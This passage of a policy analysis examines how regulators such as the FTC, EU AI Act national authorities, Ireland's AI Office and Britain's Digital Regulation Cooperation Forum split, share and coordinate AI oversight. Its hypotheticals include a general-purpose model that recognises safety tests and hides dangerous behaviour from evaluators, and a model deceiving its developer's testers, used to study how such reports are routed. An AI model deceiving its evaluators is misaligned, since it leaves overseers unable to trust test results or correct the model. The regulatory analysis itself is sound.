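A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations: it supplies misleading marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC now held that none of these applied. The tool had honest uses, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers were publishing fake reviews. The FTC also rejected the unfairness claim, because the complaint did not show a likely injury or properly weigh the tool's benefits.

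Both sides had a reasonable case. An honest customer is unlikely to need 10,000 reviews, but a draft that nobody publishes does not injure anyone. The statute allowed either conclusion, and the agency's conclusion changed when its leadership changed.

The Rytr reversal is good evidence for the sceptic, but it shows more about how an agency acts than about what it notices. Khan's FTC had already found Rytr and examined its records. Ferguson's FTC looked at the same facts and decided that the law gave it no grounds to act. The reversal would also have affected what the agency notices if the new leaders stopped looking for similar tools, but the Rytr case alone cannot show whether they did.

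Some of the agency's work also survived the change. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it cited its case against DoNotPay, the company with the "AI lawyer", as an example of the enforcement it would continue. The FTC therefore pursued false claims about AI under both chairs, but its attempt to hold a toolmaker responsible for customers' possible misuse depended on who was in charge. This is consistent with an agency's habits protecting its familiar work while its leaders decide how to handle less familiar cases. But the law could also explain much of this pattern, because false claims are easier to prove than unfairness.

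Ferguson has appealed to tradition too, writing in December 2024 that the FTC would return to its "traditional role as a cop on the beat" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (April 2026) used the same image. This is weak evidence of an agency culture, because a chairman can choose which tradition to revive. Khan's majority, for example, could have pointed to the Neovi case, which the FTC had won against a website that fraudsters used to create cheques.

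### One chairman, two approaches

The FTC dropped the Rytr order and, less than ten months later, sent the long demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency, its statute and its chairman, Ferguson, were the same both times, so something else must explain the difference.

The break-ins are an obvious reason to investigate OpenAI, since Hugging Face was undoubtedly a victim. Ferguson had objected in 2024 that nobody could identify a victim of Rytr. A chairman who wants evidence of actual harm could consistently oppose the Rytr order and investigate OpenAI.

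The White House had also changed its approach. Curi (2026) describes the FTC's demands for testimony as one of several steps the administration took to show AI companies it would be firm with them, and Ferguson was by then helping to lead the president's task force on AI. Political pressure may also have influenced which company got the most attention. When Anthropic filed for its stock market launch, it warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). On the day Anthropic pitched to investors, the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from the company's executives, and it did not name the other companies whose staff had received demands (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

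Companies selling shares list almost every risk they can think of. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models, which was a good reason to investigate it whatever the politics. But if politics did affect the choice of target, the agency's own habits explain even less of what happened.

The public record probably makes the news look more influential than it is. FTC investigations are normally secret, and ArentFox Schiff notes that outsiders rarely learn of one before the agency closes it or brings a case. The 2023 demand became public because somebody leaked it to The Washington Post. Inquiries into famous companies and notorious incidents are the most likely to leak or merit an announcement. The FTC could be investigating a near miss that no newspaper has covered without outsiders knowing.

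### One law, many authorities

The EU could provide the second comparison. The AI Act is the same in every member state, but governments can choose who enforces most of it. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* recorded their choices on 23 July 2025, shortly before the deadline for appointing authorities:

| Position in July 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Had not announced their authorities | 13 |
| Had not submitted a bill to parliament | 21 |
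| Had a plan that outsiders could examine | 14 |
| Of these 14, gave the privacy authority a supervisory role | 9 |
| Of these 14, left the privacy authority out | 5 (Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Poland) |
| Of these 14, used a new body | 5 (Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain) |

Some of these plans were tentative. Germany's was an unofficial draft, and Bulgaria's came from a minor party in its parliament. The plans ranged from one market surveillance authority to 13.

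Most member states have since designated their authorities, so there is more to compare. Belgium and the Netherlands had announced nothing in July 2025, but Belgium has now chosen a telecoms regulator and the Netherlands a privacy authority. Germany has given most of the work to its network agency by law.

The authorities have had little time to produce cases, and no published figures yet appear to compare the authorities. Each year, national authorities must report to the European Commission on the use of prohibited AI practices and what they did about it (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025, *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*). These reports could provide the first comparable data, but they will cover only the Act's few outright bans. Governments must also report every two years on their authorities' staff and money, which would help researchers separate the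 effects of an agency's budget from those of its habits.

Most of the national authorities' work will concern high-risk systems, and the first rules for those systems start in December 2027. The first full year of cases will therefore be 2028, so a serious comparison is unlikely before 2029.

### Governments choose regulators that suit them

Even good data could mislead, because governments did not assign enforcement of the AI Act at random. In Germany, a draft law left out the privacy authorities partly on the grounds that their focus on fundamental rights could hinder innovation, and the authorities objected.

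If Germany brings few cases about fundamental rights over the next few years, the reason could be the network agency's background in telecoms or the government's own aims. A government worried about barriers to innovation might have discouraged such cases whichever agency it chose, for example by keeping the budget small. The choice of agency would then reflect the government's aims rather than cause the small number of cases.

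The drafters evidently expected two agencies to enforce the same law differently. Officials who work with both agencies may be good judges of this, but this is still only an expectation.

Unlike Germany, France gave its privacy authority a role in 15 areas of AI use. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* contrasts the French authority, which talks openly with businesses, with the German authority, which is more cautious. If these reputations influenced the two governments' choices, how each agency behaved mattered more than the fact that it was a privacy authority.

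Experience with the GDPR suggests the same. Italy's and Ireland's privacy authorities enforce the same law, but Italy's acted against ChatGPT within ten days of the leak, while Ireland's has a reputation for being slow. This difference fits Gilad's model, in which each agency's identity shapes its response to pressure, better than it fits any general rule about privacy authorities. It also fits the sceptic's account, since the two authorities have different leaders and budgets, and Ireland's is responsible for many more of the largest technology companies.

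The law also varies somewhat across agencies, because privacy authorities keep their GDPR powers. A fair comparison would therefore count only cases brought under the AI Act.

### A better test

Sending the same complaint about the same product to every national authority on the same day would avoid several of these problems. Campaign groups already do something similar under privacy law. In June 2024, noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries about Meta's plans to train AI on users' posts. If authorities responded differently to identical complaints, the evidence they received and its timing could not explain why, but differences in leadership, budget and local politics still could.

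The sample would also be small. Suppose eight countries put a privacy authority in charge and eight others choose a telecoms regulator. All 16 agencies receive a complaint about the same CV-sorting software. Six of the privacy authorities open a case, but only three of the telecoms regulators do.

This difference could be due to chance, even though it looks large. If the type of agency made no difference and nine of the 16 were going to open a case anyway, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 31% of the time. A result of seven against two would be much more convincing, since a gap at least that wide would appear by chance only about 4% of the time.

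Researchers would also need to read the questions the authorities asked. Two agencies might both open a case about the CV-sorting software, one because it stored applicants' data for too long and the other because its technical documents were incomplete. Researchers who only counted cases would treat the agencies as having noticed the same problem, even if neither had asked whether the software was rejecting qualified women.

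## Whether sharing supervision closes the gaps

A privacy authority does not need to understand model deception if it can pass the evidence to an agency that does. If agencies routinely did this, where a government houses AI oversight would matter much less. But this works only if the second agency receives the evidence and can act on it, and the first may have reasons not to send it.

### Splitting, commenting and blocking

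Biber, who explained why agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure, considers giving each goal to a separate agency as one remedy. Congress did this in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had handled both the development and the safety of nuclear power, and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety. Splitting works badly when the goals are closely linked. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to have different agencies run logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, since they would constantly have to coordinate. Congress might then need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would have to balance the same goals.

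A second remedy lets one agency comment on another's decisions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, once focused mainly on approving licences quickly. In 1986 Congress told it to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. Afterwards it attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and the increase was linked to how much the wildlife agencies took part. But an agency can ignore comments, and officials are often reluctant to criticise another agency in public. German privacy authorities have this kind of role under the AI Act, as does the EU's Scientific Panel when it issues an alert.

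The third remedy is a power to block. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ask the Fish and Wildlife Service whether a project would threaten a protected species. If the Service says yes and the agency goes ahead anyway, members of the public can sue to stop the project. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam, which had cost more than $110 million, to protect a small fish. Similar lawsuits over the spotted owl did much to end the Forest Service's focus on timber.

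The Service rarely uses this power. Biber cites a study that counted over 73,000 consultations in five years. About 130 found a serious threat to a species, and 18, or roughly one in 4,000 consultations, ended a project. Agencies may have dropped their worst plans before asking, but critics say the Service plays down threats and demands few changes. Blocking also leads to expensive lawsuits, and politicians can pressure the agency that holds the power. Congress later exempted the dam from the law.

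Congress can also try to change an agency from within. Since 1970 it has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. Many hired biologists to do this, and some of the biologists changed how their agencies thought. Others ended up in isolated units that wrote justifications for decisions their colleagues had already made. An AI team inside a telecoms or privacy regulator could likewise change how the agency thinks, or end up justifying decisions it had no part in.

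### When splitting makes things worse

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. The agency had roughly 1,600 staff, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. It leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and policed their safety. Critics thought an agency responsible for developing oil fields would be too lenient with the companies that drilled them. Within about a month of the spill, the Department of the Interior announced that it would divide the work among three agencies.

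*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) tested the idea behind this reform on a large set of federal agencies and found some support for it, as regulators that also had other jobs performed worse on average. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book puts their scores 32% below those of other regulators. However, the scores came from the executive branch's ratings of its own programmes, and governments may give combined mandates to agencies whose work is already harder.

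Even so, Carrigan (2018) argues in *Clarity or collaboration* that splitting an agency can make its performance worse. The paper sets out a mathematical model with two opposing effects. An agency with competing goals is less sure which one matters most, and this harms its work. But the tasks behind those goals may depend on each other, and separate agencies coordinate them less well. Combining the tasks in one agency is better when poor coordination would do more harm than confused priorities. Carrigan also stresses that political and public preferences shape an agency's priorities, and that reorganising does not change those preferences.

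Some invented numbers show how this could apply to AI. Suppose that a combined agency detects 80 of every 100 serious failures. Two specialist agencies would each detect 90% of the failures that reach the right one, but half of all failures first reach the wrong one. If a share *f* of those referrals goes astray, the specialists detect

90 × (1 − 0.5 × *f*)

failures out of 100. When 10% of referrals fail, they detect about 86 and the split is worthwhile. When 30% fail, they detect about 77 and the combined agency does better. The two arrangements are equal when about 22% of referrals fail.

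Carrigan's model shows that a split can backfire, but not how often. For AI, the tasks are often closely linked. In the hotel-booking case, the log a privacy inspector would use to check who opened the guests' records also contains the invented approvals.

### Ireland's network

Ireland has spread AI supervision more widely than most countries have. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) lists 15 authorities with duties under the AI Act, including the central bank, the health service and the railway regulator. Nine bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the human rights commission and the children's ombudsman, also have special powers. The privacy authority and the media regulator are on both lists, so there are 22 bodies in all.

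If each authority had to keep in touch with every other, they would have 231 relationships to maintain. Ireland has therefore created a central AI Office, separate from the EU's, so that each authority needs only one main contact. Under the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), the Irish office coordinates the authorities, helps them share information, supports joint investigations and gives them access to AI experts. Poland tried to solve the same problem by giving several regulators seats on one commission.

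The Irish office also has to keep a register of the AI incidents that companies must report under the AI Act. The law also provides for a forum where the authorities exchange information. Under an early outline, the forum would meet at least every three months, according to RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The register could show that one model was causing problems in both hospitals and banks, but it will contain little about problems that nobody has a duty to report.

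The 15 authorities keep the power to inspect and penalise companies, so the Irish office can bring them together but cannot take over a case they neglect. The office must also promote AI innovation, which gives it competing goals of its own. Ministers can order it to follow government policy on AI, except in its work on coordination and information sharing.

The network is too new to have results. The Act took effect on 31 July 2026, the day after the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) welcomed the office's first chief executive. The department's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) did not bring into force two entries in the list of authorities that can use the Act's main procedure for fines. They appear to be the media regulator and the privacy authority.

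### What rights bodies can demand

Under the AI Act, rights bodies can obtain documents about high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and exam scoring, when their work requires it. If the documents do not settle whether a system has violated someone's rights, the rights bodies can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

Suppose several women complain to Ireland's human rights commission about software that ranks job applicants, and the company's documents report only the software's overall accuracy. The commission could ask for a test with pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's sex. It could do this even if its lawyers did not know how to run the test and the authority with the technical staff had not spotted the discrimination.

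The request must give the commission's reasons for suspecting a violation. Lynch and Davis explain that the authority must then consider the request and say what it proposes to do. The EU law is firmer and requires the authority to organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body that asked for it. An Irish authority that refused might therefore have trouble defending its decision.

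These powers will be of limited use until December 2027, when companies must start producing most of the documents. They also cover only high-risk systems, so a rights body cannot use them to investigate a general-purpose model that deceives its developer unless the model is part of such a system.

### Britain's voluntary forum

In 2020 Britain's privacy, communications and competition regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. The forum has no legal powers. Its members compare plans, do joint research and try to give companies consistent advice. In 2024 they began a one-year trial of a service that let a company send a question about AI or digital technology to all four regulators at once and get a joint answer.

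Cooperation has been most useful where the regulators' aims conflict. Google planned to stop advertisers from tracking Chrome users across websites, which promised better privacy but could also have strengthened Google's own advertising business. Either regulator alone could easily have missed one of these effects. The competition authority worked with the privacy regulator and in 2022 accepted binding commitments from Google. Google later abandoned the plan, so nobody knows how well the commitments would have worked.

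In 2021, a House of Lords committee recommended putting the forum on a legal footing, with power to resolve conflicts between its members, but the government did not adopt the idea. Confidentiality law also limits what the members can tell each other. It is a crime for staff at any of the four to disclose certain information about companies unless a legal exception applies.

The forum cannot give its members powers that none of them has. In the Grok case, the privacy regulator could investigate images that Ofcom could not. If a model deceived its developer's testers without using personal data or misleading customers, probably none of the four members could act. The AI Security Institute, which would understand the problem best, is not a member.

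### A tip about a deceptive model

Suppose an employee of an AI developer in Dublin writes to Ireland's privacy authority, saying that a general-purpose model already on sale recognises safety tests and hides dangerous behaviour from its evaluators. The employee attaches test records, which contain no personal data.

The privacy authority has no case under the GDPR. It has none under the AI Act either, because its main role there concerns high-risk uses in areas such as policing and border control. The EU's AI Office can investigate, but the report has to be passed from Dublin to Brussels.

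EU whistleblower law requires an authority that cannot deal with an employee's report to pass it to one that can, and to tell the employee. The law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. But it protects only people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, so if an independent researcher sent the same records, the privacy authority would probably have no duty to forward them. The Irish rule on serious incidents would not help, because it covers only incidents that companies report about high-risk systems.

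The privacy authority can approach the Irish AI Office, the country's contact point for the AI Act. The Act's confidentiality rules also allow national authorities and the European Commission to exchange information.

The privacy authority generally cannot reveal who the employee is without consent. If only five people had access to the test records, forwarding those records might identify the source. The authority must also protect the developer's trade secrets, and in Ireland it is a crime to break the AI Act's confidentiality rules without a reasonable excuse. Officials risk prosecution for sharing too much but will probably face no penalty for sharing too little, so cautious ones may hold back information they could lawfully share.

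The report could stop in several places:

| What the privacy authority receives | Must it pass the report on? | Where the report could stop |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's report with no personal data | Yes | At the first reading, if staff see no privacy issue and close the file |
| The same report from an independent researcher | Probably not | In the authority's inbox |
| An employee's report that includes customers' chats | Yes, at least for the part it cannot handle | In the authority's own case about the chats |
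| A company's report that a high-risk police system violated people's rights, after December 2027 | Yes, to the rights bodies | With the rights bodies, if nobody tells the EU's AI Office about the underlying model |

The report that contains customers' chats may be the easiest to lose track of. The privacy authority would have a good case over the chats and could fine the developer for them without anyone asking what happened to the rest of the report.

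Germany requires authorities to send the network agency a copy of every AI Act complaint. This is a simple safeguard because no official has to decide whether a complaint is important enough to share. Even with such a rule, the EU's AI Office would need staff with time to read the complaints.

In practice, agencies have a mixed record of alerting each other to problems. Italy's privacy authority did not learn of the ChatGPT leak from its Irish counterpart, but another agency did tell California's Department of Motor Vehicles about information that Cruise had left out.

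### Overlaps and gaps

Two agencies overlap when they pursue the same case. They leave a gap when each assumes the other is handling a case, or when neither has the power to handle it.

The public record contains many more cases of agencies overlapping, as in the inquiries into Grok, DeepSeek and the break-ins, than of agencies waiting for each other. Clear cases of waiting are hard to find, and the handling of the ChatGPT leak is the closest. More often, a case stalled because no agency clearly had the power to act. This happened with the case over ChatGPT's launch after the Italian court's ruling.

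However, investigations get news coverage, while a report that two agencies both ignore may leave no public record, so gaps could be much more common than they look. A government could check by sending staged reports to its own agencies and counting how many reach the right one.

*The More the Merrier* (Biber, 2012) notes that scholars disagree about whether overlap causes gaps. Some think agencies with shared responsibility leave the work to each other. Others value overlap because one agency may catch a mistake the other missed. Suppose an agency working alone would detect half of all failures. Two such agencies would together detect 75% if their searches were independent. But if each relaxed because of the other and detected only 30%, together they would detect 51%, barely more than one agency alone. A second agency would also add little if both relied on the same news reports, as regulators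 did after the break-ins.

Overlap also helps when companies try to influence regulators. Biber points out that if either of two agencies can act alone, an interest group has to win over both to prevent action. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) describes research by Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell, who were also reluctant to treat all conflict between agencies as a fault.

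In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German competition case against Meta that depended partly on privacy law. It held that a competition authority in this position must consult the privacy authority but can continue if it gets no answer within a reasonable time. Governments could adopt the same rule for agencies with overlapping responsibilities for AI, so that one agency's failure to reply would not end another's case.

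### Duplicated demands

Companies fairly complain that agencies' requests overlap. After the break-ins, several agencies wanted much the same facts from OpenAI. The engineers who can answer such questions are often the ones who should be fixing the fault, and a small company may have only one or two of them. Agencies' different deadlines and definitions also create work that doesn't help anyone understand the danger better.

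Companies can also face two penalties for the same conduct. Belgium's BIPT, which regulates post as well as telecoms, fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million for the same practice. A court annulled the first fine, but the EU's Court of Justice still had to decide whether the second was lawful. In 2022 it ruled that two authorities may punish the same conduct only under strict conditions, including that they coordinate and keep the total penalty proportionate.

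Much of the duplicated paperwork is avoidable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place for companies to report cyber incidents and data breaches, which would send each report to the authorities that need it. AI incidents could be reported the same way. A company would describe the event once, and each agency could ask only about what was missing. This would reduce the company's work and make reports less likely to get stuck with the wrong agency.

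Shared reports have risks. More people would hold sensitive details about a model's weaknesses, and companies might write less in their reports if they knew every regulator would read them. Agencies should also remain free to ask different questions, as they usefully did in the Grok case.

Conflicting orders are harder to fix than duplicate forms. A safety regulator may want a company to keep detailed records of everything an AI agent does, including its conversations with customers, while a privacy authority may want those conversations deleted as soon as possible. Unless the two agreed on what to keep, for how long and who could see it, the company would have to disobey one of them.
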